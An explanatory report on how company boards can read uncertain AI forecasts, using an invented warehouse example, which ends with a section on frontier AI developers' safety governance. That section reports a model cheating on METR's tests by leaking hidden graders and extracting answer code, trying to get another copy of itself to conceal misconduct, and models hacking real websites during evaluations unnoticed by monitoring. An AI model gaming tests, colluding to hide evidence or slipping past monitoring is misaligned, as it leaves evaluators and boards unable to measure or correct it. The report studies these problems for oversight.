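Before sending out its paper, management can test whether AI summaries keep the warning. An analyst could use the board-approved tool to produce ten one-page summaries, each in a new conversation, and count how many mention the 30% error near the sea. If some leave it out, the analyst can move the warning closer to the main figure and try again. Even if all ten include it, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Directors who use other tools or ask for shorter summaries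 may also lose the warning more often.

### The lack of evidence from real boards

No published experiment appears to have compared real boards' decisions on the same paper with and without AI confidence figures. The participants in the Nvidia experiment were the most similar to board members, but they forecast a share price rather than deciding whether to approve a proposal. The participants in the nurse-scheduling study read forecasts about their own kind of work, but their choices did not affect patients.

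Boards could do better than the participants in these experiments, since directors can question the author and some will know the industry well. But they could also do worse, because directors may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right and have few similar decisions to learn from, whereas shift planners can find out within weeks. Directors also face social pressure that anonymous online participants don't, and may not want to hold up a meeting over one doubtful number.

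The insurer therefore has no good basis for treating a confidence figure as a safeguard on its own. If a doubt remains after staff have checked the paper, directors need to know how that doubt could affect the proposal and what they can still do about it, such as waiting for more data or approving a smaller launch.

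## What does a decision paper that shows its uncertainty look like, and how can a board use it?

Most AI guidance for boards is about keeping papers confidential and having a person check the output. Both are sensible, but a confidential and carefully checked forecast can still be wrong. Directors need to know how wrong it could be and what they can do about it. Management can usually put that on one page.

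### What current guidance asks for

AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* gives directors six questions and six red flags, but none is about how often a tool is wrong, which cases it handles badly or what assumptions its output depends on. Five of the twelve are about secure tools, confidentiality or access to information. One is about directors who rely on an AI summary without reading the papers, and another is about AI output that nobody has verified. The other five cover training, advice and the boundary between the board and management.

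AICD was writing mainly about directors' own use of AI, so it had less reason to discuss management's forecasts, but it wants company secretaries to make sure that management's papers don't rely unduly on AI without human verification. One of its case studies describes a practice close to marking doubtful answers. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales gave its board a chatbot trained on the institute's own papers and relevant regulation. When the chatbot can't find an answer there, it prompts directors for permission to use outside information, so they know the answer has a different basis.

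The more recent *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), from the AICD, lists inaccurate and unexplainable outputs among the main risks of AI. It recommends that directors know enough to understand a tool's deficiencies, including poor data.

*AI Governance in the Boardroom*, from the UK's Institute of Directors, a membership body, comes nearer to asking about uncertainty. It warns boards to watch for overly confident language without a clear source, and for sudden changes in the claims a report makes. It suggests asking "Where does this information come from?" and whether senior leaders have the training to challenge assumptions. It also recommends that companies check whether their data is complete and representative, which could reveal a weak area. But its checklists don't include a confidence grade for a particular figure or a list of the assumptions behind a recommendation.

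*An assessment of AI oversight effectiveness*, a short questionnaire for boards from the accounting firm EY, has a part headed "Information and assumptions", where directors rate how far they agree that their board regularly pressure-tests management's assumptions about AI. The prompt is useful, but a director could tick "strongly agree" without being able to name any of those assumptions.

Other American guidance has similar priorities. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memo by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of the accounting firm PwC, recommends secure tools and human review. It also suggests agreeing in advance what a director should do if their own AI analysis contradicts management's figures. The director would take the discrepancy to a named manager, preferably before the meeting, and to the chair if necessary. Goodwin advises directors to test an AI tool's output and treat it as one input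 among several. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a membership body, includes an oversight checklist in its guide, *AI and Board Governance*.

Company policies on directors' use of AI follow the same order of priorities. Of the 72 public companies that answered a question about these policies in Deloitte's survey with the Society for Corporate Governance, 28% had guidance on security, confidentiality or legal privilege for board materials, and only 8% expected anyone to check AI output. About half had no policy for the board.

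Putting confidentiality first makes sense because a company can't take back a leaked paper. But a board could follow nearly all of this advice and still not learn that its forecast fails for new products. Management has to include that information in the decision paper.

### An uncertainty statement for an invented warehouse

Suppose a retailer is considering a £40 million warehouse for online orders in the north of England. The company, people and figures are invented. An AI model forecasts 50,000 orders a week by the third year. Management calls demand "high" if it reaches at least 45,000 orders a week, which is 90% of the forecast, and "low" if it doesn't. The gains and losses are ten-year totals in today's money, after paying for the building.

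| Uncertainty statement (invented example) | |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Approve £40 million for the northern warehouse. |
| Where we used AI | A supplier's model forecast demand. A language model drafted the market section (pages 6–9). |
| What we checked | Internal audit tested the model on 20 past regional launches. The finance team traced all 31 factual claims on pages 6–9 to their sources, corrected three and deleted one. We have not seen the model's training data. |
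| Likely results | 70% chance of high demand and a £20 million gain. 30% chance of low demand and a £16 million loss. Expected gain: £9.2 million. |
| Evidence for the 70% | Demand reached 90% of the forecast in 14 of the 20 past launches. The 95% interval is 48% to 85%, if those launches are a good guide to this one. |
| Where the forecast is weak | Furniture, which we have sold online for only 18 months. Past furniture forecasts were 25% too high. Furniture makes up a fifth of forecast orders. |
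| Key assumptions | Our main competitor does not open a warehouse nearby. (We think there is a 20% chance that it will, which would cut the chance of high demand to 40%.) If demand is low, we can sell the building for £15 million. |
| Who disagrees | The head of stores puts the chance of high demand at 50%, because the model learned partly from orders placed during pandemic lockdowns. |
| What would change our recommendation | A chance of high demand below 44%. |
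| What we could still find out | A six-month pilot from a rented building would cost £300,000. |

The expected gain is the average of the two results, weighted by their chances:

(0.7 × £20 million) − (0.3 × £16 million) = £9.2 million

The £9.2 million is a probability-weighted average of two outcomes, a gain of about £20 million if demand is high and a loss of about £16 million if it is low. Real demand could produce many results in between, but these two are enough to show that the decision depends on the chance of high demand. If that chance is p, the warehouse breaks even on average when 20p = 16(1 − p), which gives p = 16/36, or about 44%.

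Directors can use these figures to see which doubts matter. If the furniture forecast is 25% too high again, the warehouse will get 8,000 furniture orders a week instead of 10,000. Total orders would be 48,000, which still counts as high demand. The statement should include the weakness in the furniture forecast, but that weakness alone can't reverse the recommendation.

The head of stores' doubt is more serious, because a 50% chance of high demand reduces the expected gain to £2 million. That still favours building, but leaves far less room for another mistake. If the retailer could sell the building for only £6 million, the loss under low demand would grow to £25 million, and the chance of high demand needed to break even would rise to 56%. Building would still have an expected gain of £6.5 million at management's 70%, but an expected loss of £2.5 million at the head of stores' 50%.

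So the board could accept the full warehouse if only one of the doubts is correct, but should reject it if both are. A director who noticed this would ask who valued the building, although the valuation has nothing to do with AI.

"Internal audit tested the model on 20 past regional launches" is more useful than "management has reviewed the model" because it is specific enough for a director to know whom to question and what to ask for. If internal audit had never tested the forecast, the evidence row should read "not tested", and the board would have good reason to send the paper back.

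### How much is more information worth?

A board that is unsure about a forecast may want a pilot, but it can easily spend too much on one. No pilot can be worth more than the value of perfect information, which is the gain from knowing the answer before deciding.

Suppose the retailer could know for certain whether demand will be high. In the 70% of cases where it will be, the retailer builds and gains £20 million. In the other 30%, it doesn't build and loses nothing. The average is £14 million, £4.8 million more than the £9.2 million it expects without the information. The extra £4.8 million comes from avoiding a £16 million loss that has a 30% chance of happening.

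A real pilot will be worth less because its result can be wrong. In the table, "accuracy" is the chance of a good pilot result if demand will be high, and also the chance of a bad one if demand will be low.

| Accuracy of the pilot | Chance of high demand after a good result | Chance of high demand after a bad result | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 50% | £0 |
| 80% | 90% | 37% | £1.0 million |
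| 90% | 95% | 21% | £2.9 million |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | £4.8 million |

The pilot with 70% accuracy is worth nothing, even though it would give the retailer some information about demand. After a bad result, the chance of high demand would still be 50%, which is above the 44% break-even value, so the board should build anyway.

The pilot with 80% accuracy can change the decision. There is a 56% chance that it gives a good result and demand is high, and a 6% chance that it gives a good result and demand is low. If the retailer builds only after a good result, its expected gain is (0.56 × £20 million) − (0.06 × £16 million), or £10.24 million. This is £1.04 million more than building without a pilot.

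The pilot costs £300,000. If the six-month delay costs another £800,000 in lost business, the total is £1.1 million and the board should turn the pilot down. If the pilot were 90% accurate, it would be well worth the money. Management therefore needs to estimate the pilot's accuracy before asking for the budget, perhaps by checking how well early sales predicted later demand in the 20 past launches.

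These values assume the board cares only about the average result. If a £16 million loss would bankrupt the retailer, it could reasonably pay more than £4.8 million to avoid one.

### How findings lead to decisions

Once an AI system has been tested, the Institute of Directors says a board can approve it, narrow its scope, delay it or veto it. Narrowing the scope is suitable when the system has a known weak area. The insurer's board, for example, could let its system sort inland claims and keep people in charge of coastal ones. For an investment that depends on an AI forecast, a board can also buy more information or pay somebody else to take on part of the risk.

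Suppose the directors ask management for two alternatives to the full warehouse. The retailer could build half now for £22 million and add the other half if demand is high. Building in two stages costs more overall, so the gain under high demand falls to £17 million, but the loss under low demand is only £6 million. Or the retailer could build the full warehouse and pay a logistics company £1.5 million now to commit to renting the spare space if demand is low. The rent would then save the retailer £7 million.

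| Option | High demand | Low demand | Expected gain at 70% | Expected gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full warehouse | £20 million gain | £16 million loss | £9.2 million | £2.0 million |
| Two stages | £17 million gain | £6 million loss | £10.1 million | £5.5 million |
| Full warehouse with a tenant | £18.5 million gain | £10.5 million loss | £9.8 million | £4.0 million |

**The board can approve the warehouse in stages.** Building in two stages has the highest expected gain whether management or the head of stores is right, so the board doesn't have to settle their disagreement. The 44% break-even value in the original statement is incomplete because it compares the full warehouse only with building nothing. The full warehouse is better than two stages only if the chance of high demand is above 77%.

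**Approving in full** makes sense if the company can afford the bad result, there is no better alternative, and the recommendation would still hold if the plausible doubts proved correct. If the retailer could not build in stages or find a tenant, the full warehouse would be defensible on either estimate of demand, provided the directors trust the resale value.

**Hedge.** A hedge is an arrangement that pays off when the main plan goes badly. The tenant's promise is worth £2.1 million on average (30% of £7 million) and costs £1.5 million. It would be especially useful if the site had to be developed all at once. It would also help if the board limited the loss on any one project to £12 million, because the full warehouse could lose more than that unless the promise was in place.

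The board should **commission a test** when a plausible result would change its decision and the test is worth more than it costs, including the cost of delay. If the board can build in stages, even perfect information is worth only £3.9 million (£14 million minus £10.1 million), because staging already avoids much of the loss.

**Defer.** Waiting is most attractive when the answer will arrive anyway. Suppose the competitor will announce its plans in ten weeks and the full warehouse is the only option. There is a 20% chance that the competitor will open nearby, in which case the chance of high demand drops to 40% and building has an expected loss of £1.6 million. Waiting for the announcement would let the board avoid that loss, so it is worth 20% of £1.6 million, or £320,000. If the landowner wants £500,000 to hold the site for ten weeks, the board should go ahead without waiting, even though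 the announcement could reverse the recommendation.

The board should **reject** the plan if the chance of high demand is below the break-even value and no alternative is better than doing nothing. It should also reject the plan if the company could not survive the bad result and no hedge against it is worth the price. If nobody can defend an estimate of the chance of high demand, the board should usually return the paper with a specific request rather than reject the idea.

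### Questions for directors, and what a bad answer sounds like

A good question asks for something that management can produce, such as a number, a name or a document.

| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
| How did this model perform on cases like ours? | "The supplier reports 94% accuracy." |
| Who checked the forecast, and do they report to the sponsor? | "The whole team has been through it several times." |
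| Where does this figure come from? | "The AI found it, and we asked it to confirm." |
| What would make you withdraw the recommendation? | "We can't see that happening." |
| Who disagrees, and what figure would they use? | "Everyone is fully aligned." |
| What else did you compare this with? | "The alternative is doing nothing." |
| What could we learn before we commit, and at what cost? | "There's always more research we could do." |
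| Can we afford the bad result? | "It's only a 30% chance." |

Some of these answers may be true but incomplete. The supplier may well have measured 94%, but a director still needs to know which cases it tested. The project team may all agree only because nobody asked the head of stores. "It's only a 30% chance" gives the likelihood when the director asked about the cost.

"We don't know" can be a good answer if the manager then explains what it would take to find out. If directors punish managers for saying it, they will hear it less often, and in the next paper managers will probably state a figure confidently without evidence.

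Directors should also ask how the answer to a question would affect their decision. If the board would approve the warehouse whatever the furniture forecast, it has little reason to spend twenty minutes of the meeting on that forecast. The board should spend much more of that time on the question about alternatives, because in this example that question led to a better plan.

### What to put in the minutes

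Minutes should record enough for an outsider to understand why the board decided as it did. The retailer's minute could be short:

> The board considered building the full warehouse, building in two stages and not building. It discussed management's estimate of a 70% chance of high demand and the head of stores' estimate of 50%, and noted that building in two stages had the highest expected gain under both estimates. The board approved £22 million for the first stage. The second stage requires a further decision under the review triggers in appendix B. Ms Shah voted against the proposal because she doubted the resale value.

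The minute records the figures the board relied on, which gives some protection against hindsight. If demand turns out to be low, people may remember the danger as obvious, but the minute will show that the directors put the chance of low demand at 30% to 50% and chose a plan that limited the loss.

The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland suggests that boards ask whether they can trace AI-supported decisions and whether their records would withstand legal scrutiny. To make the warehouse decision traceable, the company secretary should keep the final paper with the date and version of the forecast. If the supplier updates the model, the old forecast may be impossible to reproduce.

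Using an AI tool to write the minutes carries risks. AICD warns that recordings and transcripts can contain errors, and that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain them. If a transcript contradicts the approved minutes, a court may question whether the minutes are the authoritative record. Directors may also speak less frankly when they know that software is recording them. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) also warns of legal risks in how these tools process, distribute and store data, but concludes that companies don't need to rule them out entirely.

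A board that uses such a tool should agree beforehand who will check the draft and how long the company will keep the recording. The checker should pay particular attention to numbers and reservations, which AI summaries can omit.

### How to set a review trigger

A review trigger is an event that the board agrees in advance will reopen a decision. Henderson and Smith, in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, recommend something similar for company strategy. The board and management would identify signals, such as rising investment in competitors that specialise in AI. Management would then monitor these signals and tell the board when they appear. Corporate Board Member's *As Gen AI Enters The Boardroom, Five Director Must-Dos For 2026* also advises boards to oversee the accuracy of generative AI continuously instead of approving it once.

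"Management will monitor demand" is too vague to work as a trigger, because nobody has agreed what level of demand would matter or what would happen next. The retailer's board could adopt these four:

- If orders average more than 27,000 a week for eight weeks after the first stage opens, management brings the board a proposal for the second stage.
- If orders average less than 20,000 a week over the same period, management looks for a tenant and drops the second stage.
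- If the competitor applies to build a warehouse nearby, the finance director tells the chair within five working days and signs no new building contract until the board has met.
- If the supplier replaces the forecasting model, internal audit tests the new one before anyone uses its forecasts.

The eight-week average stops one bad week from setting off a review. The finance director, not the project's sponsor, should watch the figures. The board also needs a fixed review date, perhaps a year after opening, in case orders stay between the two thresholds or something goes wrong that the triggers don't cover.

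The timing of a review probably matters more than most boards realise. Suppose the retailer is building the full warehouse and reviews the project after spending £5 million that it can't recover. Stopping now would lose that £5 million. Continuing would still lead to a £20 million gain if demand is high or a £16 million loss if it isn't. If p is the chance of high demand, continuing is better on average when 20p − 16(1 − p) is greater than −5, which means when p is above about 31%.

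| Money already spent and lost if the project stops | Chance of high demand needed to continue |
|---|---|
| £0 | 44% |
| £5 million | 31% |
| £10 million | 17% |
| £15 million | 3% |

Once the retailer has spent £15 million, almost no bad news would justify stopping, because the remaining cost is smaller while the possible return is the same. Continuing is then the better choice, not a case of throwing good money after bad. A review at that point can do little except confirm the project, so the board should schedule its main review before management signs the largest contract.

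A trigger should also cover changes in the evidence behind the decision. EY says boards can strengthen their oversight by revisiting earlier decisions as AI changes. For the retailer, a much better forecasting model might justify reconsidering the second stage, but reopening the first stage would be pointless once the building was finished.

The company should also record its estimates so that it can check their calibration later. The outcome at one warehouse can't show whether 70% was right, and even the results of twenty decisions could still depend heavily on luck.

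### Three objections

Statements like this could become boilerplate. After a few meetings, somebody might copy last month's page, change the title and write "AI outputs may contain errors and management has applied appropriate oversight". Companies already have plenty of standard wording that nobody reads, and requiring the statement in every paper would probably add to it.

A statement of uncertainty is too generic if it would still make sense in a different paper, as the sentence about appropriate oversight would. The furniture forecast and the head of stores' 50% estimate are specific enough to pass this test. The company secretary could return any statement that fails it. Requiring the statement only when a material doubt remains would also spare authors from having to invent uncertainty for routine papers. A determined author could still fill the statement with specific but trivial doubts,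 so somebody other than the sponsor should decide what goes in it.

Executives may also complain, with some reason, that showing uncertainty slows decisions. AICD warns of "analysis paralysis" when AI gives a board more and more data, and DeNicola and colleagues argue that a board that adopts AI too slowly may take on more risk than one that phases it in sensibly. Delay can also cost the retailer money, since it loses sales every month it goes without a worthwhile warehouse.

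But the board can also use the calculations to decide when to stop researching. They gave the retailer's board a reason to refuse a pilot with 70% accuracy and to avoid paying £500,000 to wait for the competitor's announcement. Without them, a nervous director could have asked for more research at every meeting, and nobody could have shown that it wasn't worth the cost. The page takes time to write, mostly because somebody has to test the forecast, which they should do anyway for a £40 million investment.

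The objection about litigation is harder to answer. If the warehouse fails, a shareholder's lawyer could quote the 30% chance of a £16 million loss and the warning from the head of stores. DeNicola and colleagues worry about lawyers, regulators and activist investors cherry-picking from the prompts and answers that directors leave behind when they use AI. A candid statement of uncertainty could give them more to pick from.

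Leaving the doubt out has legal risks too. The head of stores will remember giving the warning, and her emails may still exist. The company would then have to explain why the paper contained only the optimistic figure. In the Star case, the business judgment rule did not protect Bekier on a matter he had never considered. If the paper sets out the doubt and the minutes explain the response, together they are evidence that the directors considered it.

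This protection depends on the board responding. If the directors read that the forecast is weak but ask nothing and approve the full warehouse, the statement could well hurt them, because it proves they knew. A lawyer should therefore review how the page describes legal claims or disputes, and may want to put legal advice in a separate privileged document. The lawyer shouldn't remove the forecast's error rate or the head of stores' estimate, since the directors need both to choose between the full warehouse and two stages.

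## How do AI developers put uncertain safety findings before their own boards?

The companies that build the most capable AI models face a harder version of the insurer's problem. Before a release, their staff must judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power grid or work against its own developer. The tests are new, models sometimes cheat on them, and there is no record of past catastrophes to base a probability on. Someone must then summarise the results for the people in charge.

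These companies also publish more about their internal decisions than most, so outsiders can see who decides and how staff word their findings.

### Who receives the findings and who can stop a release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The report covers whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues look for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

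Anthropic's board receives the approved report and the internal criticism of it, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

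Whether the board must approve a decision therefore depends on the kind of argument executives use, not on how unsure they are. If executives wrote that they could no longer measure a model's abilities but thought the risk acceptable, the policy would not require them to get the board's approval. Directors could still object, but only after the executives had made the decision.

Other routes to Anthropic's board are stronger. Directors get quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Staff can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted Risk Report, so if an executive softened a finding, many readers might notice.

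Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee can delay a release until the company addresses a safety concern. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, their terms included the committee's power to halt releases.

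OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major model releases. This gives OpenAI's directors clearer power to stop a launch than Anthropic's policy gives its board. But they can use that power only if they hear about doubts in time, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation goes to executives first.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, since revised, called for internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. It did not list the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, among the reviewing bodies.

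### One test with three results

In June 2026, METR (2026), an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need for the task.

In one task, the model cheated by hiding code in an early submission that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

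| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the test to measure reliably |

For example, suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the analyst leaves out the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

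None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding an answer key. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

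A board that saw only one of these numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion. At 11.3 hours, the model looks roughly equal to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. At 270 hours, the model looks able to do nearly seven weeks of a person's work. The test tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the 270-hour figure is a guess about tasks far longer than any tested.

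The average of the three would be no better, since it would not answer any question a director might ask. METR did not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. A short entry in a board paper could report this accurately:

> METR could not reliably measure how long a task the model can complete. Its estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR still believes the model falls short of our Critical level for AI self-improvement. It bases this on other benchmark scores, which we supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI.

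The last two sentences matter most because directors can see from them that METR's conclusion did not depend on choosing between 11 and 270 hours. The key assumption is that the other benchmark scores are sound. A director could ask whether the model cheated on those tests too, and whether anyone outside OpenAI had checked.

METR also found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch this behaviour, it would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less cheating, because the model might have learned to hide it. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct.

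This makes a fall in reported incidents hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and the company's monitoring catches 20% of the cases, which gives 20 reports. The next model produces only 5. It may have misbehaved 25 times with the same monitoring, or 100 times while the monitoring caught only 5%. A chart of reported incidents would look the same in both cases. Directors therefore also need an estimate of the detection rate. Staff could get a partial estimate by planting fake incidents and counting how many the monitoring catches.

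### What "cannot rule out" means

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

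"Cannot rule out" gives no probability. Suppose testers let a model attack a well-defended network 20 times and it fails every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If the company's limit is 1%, staff cannot rule out that the model exceeds it. They would say the same if nobody had run the test. They could also truthfully say it about a model that had succeeded three times in 20, though it would be more useful to tell a director about the three successes.

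A director who reads that a danger "cannot be ruled out" should ask what result would have ruled it out and whether anyone has tried to get that result. The answers show whether the company needs more tests or has already seen worrying evidence.

*Path to Astra* reports that on 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. The August wording, "cannot rule out", had therefore been a useful warning, largely because OpenAI acted on it before it had a firm answer. One case can't show how often such a finding is later confirmed.

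In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy at the time required one only for models above the threshold.

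By contrast, one of Anthropic's current commitments applies only when the evidence about competitors is clear. If the company has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If the evidence is unclear, the promise does not apply, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. A developer will seldom have clear evidence of what its rivals are about to do, so a board should know whether a rule still requires caution when the evidence is uncertain.

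### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic describes some of its risks with words such as "low" and "very low", and its documents from the summer of 2026 show how much the assessments behind those labels can change.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a mistake in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A system card is the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. The executive summary had called alignment risk, broadly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, "low", but the main text called it "very low". Anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating. The summary overstated Anthropic's assessment of the risk, but understating it would be just as easy and harder to forgive.

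In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 "very low" largely by comparing it with Fable 5, which already had that rating. Anthropic reasons in Opus 5's *System Card* (2026) that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This argument is reasonable and saves repeating a lot of work, but a mistake in Fable 5's rating would carry over to Opus 5. A board paper should make this clear, since the two ratings look like separate pieces of evidence.

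In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the full rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Mythos Preview was a much stronger model from earlier in the year. Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not enough to change the label, so a director who compared only the labels would have missed the increase.

In August, Anthropic's new Risk Report raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still thought its detailed argument supported "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain.

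So the August rating combines the danger with the strength of the evidence, which the official scales for intelligence and climate reports keep apart. A director could read the change as "the models have become more dangerous" when Anthropic mainly meant "we are less sure than we were". The board could have had the two on separate lines:

| | Anthropic's August position |
|---|---|
| Risk, if the detailed argument is right | Very low |
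| Confidence in that argument | Lower than before |
| Overall rating | Low |

Confidence fell partly because the tests have become too easy. The August report covers an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about this model than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If one model scores 98 out of 100 and a better one scores 99, the test can't show how much better the second one is.

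Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating, but not with all the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour. He pointed out that models in the company's own evaluations had unintended internet access and had hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The monitoring may well have improved since then, but the missed incidents were direct evidence of how well it worked, and a board would need to see them next to the claim.

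### Thresholds that change

"The model has not crossed the threshold" can also mislead if the threshold has moved, even though it sounds firmer than "low". Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new definition.

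Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat it was worried about more closely. That is a legitimate reason, since a model could help a well-funded team in many small ways without replacing the few specialists the team can't recruit. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February, and acknowledges that the idea has been hard to turn into a test.

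Mowshowitz thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a threshold, especially when a model may be about to cross it. He also accepts that companies would not dare to write strict rules if they could never relax them. If a threshold changes, the board should see the result under both the old and new definitions. In this case, the result might have read "possibly crossed under the old wording, not crossed under the new".

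### What the law requires

Governments have started to regulate how developers manage these risks, and the companies have written separate documents to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its scaling policy, according to its transparency website.

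The California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they use outside assessors. It does not require a board to approve a release, and it lets companies decide how much outside assessment they need.

Its whistleblower rules involve the board more directly. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a danger to the public. The company must share those reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person. This is one of the few legal rules that bring a safety concern to the directors even if the executives think it is unimportant. But a quarter is a long time between updates when a company may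 release several models in three months.

Companies that sign the EU code must give somebody responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, which can be a board committee or another suitable independent body. They should also have independent outside evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

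Neither the California law nor the code has a rule about how to word an uncertain finding. A developer could follow both and still give its directors a rating of "low" without explaining whether it refers to the level of danger or the strength of the evidence.

### Do developers grade their own work?

All these arrangements let the developer choose which dangers to study, design many of the tests, interpret the results and decide whether they allow a release. Its executives usually want to release the model, so they have the same bias as the sponsor of any other proposal.

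An outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report supports this criticism. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Much of that evidence came from an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

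The sample was too small to support a strong conclusion. Even if the 16 people were a random sample of the research staff and all had answered "no", up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). METR also objected that people find such survey questions hard to answer accurately, and that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could do all of the research itself.

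METR nevertheless agreed with the rating because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field. Telling the board only that "the outside reviewer agrees that the risk is very low" would therefore have been true but badly misleading, because it would have left out the finding that Anthropic's method could not support its conclusion. If the company used the same method on a stronger model, there might be no other evidence to support the conclusion.

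Developers reply that they are bringing in outside evaluators, and these examples show that this can help. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after METR's review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safety restrictions and let it read the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's policy bars organisations with a financial stake in the company from serving as reviewers, and the Trust must approve the reviewer.

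But the developers control much of the process. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions because of their review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

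Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI research is dramatically accelerating progress. The Trust has been able to request a review of any report since April 2026, but did not do so for the August report.

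Timing also weakens these reviews. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. Directors could therefore use a report for more than five weeks before learning that a reviewer found a serious flaw. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later. That change would be especially useful to the board.

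### What the public cannot see

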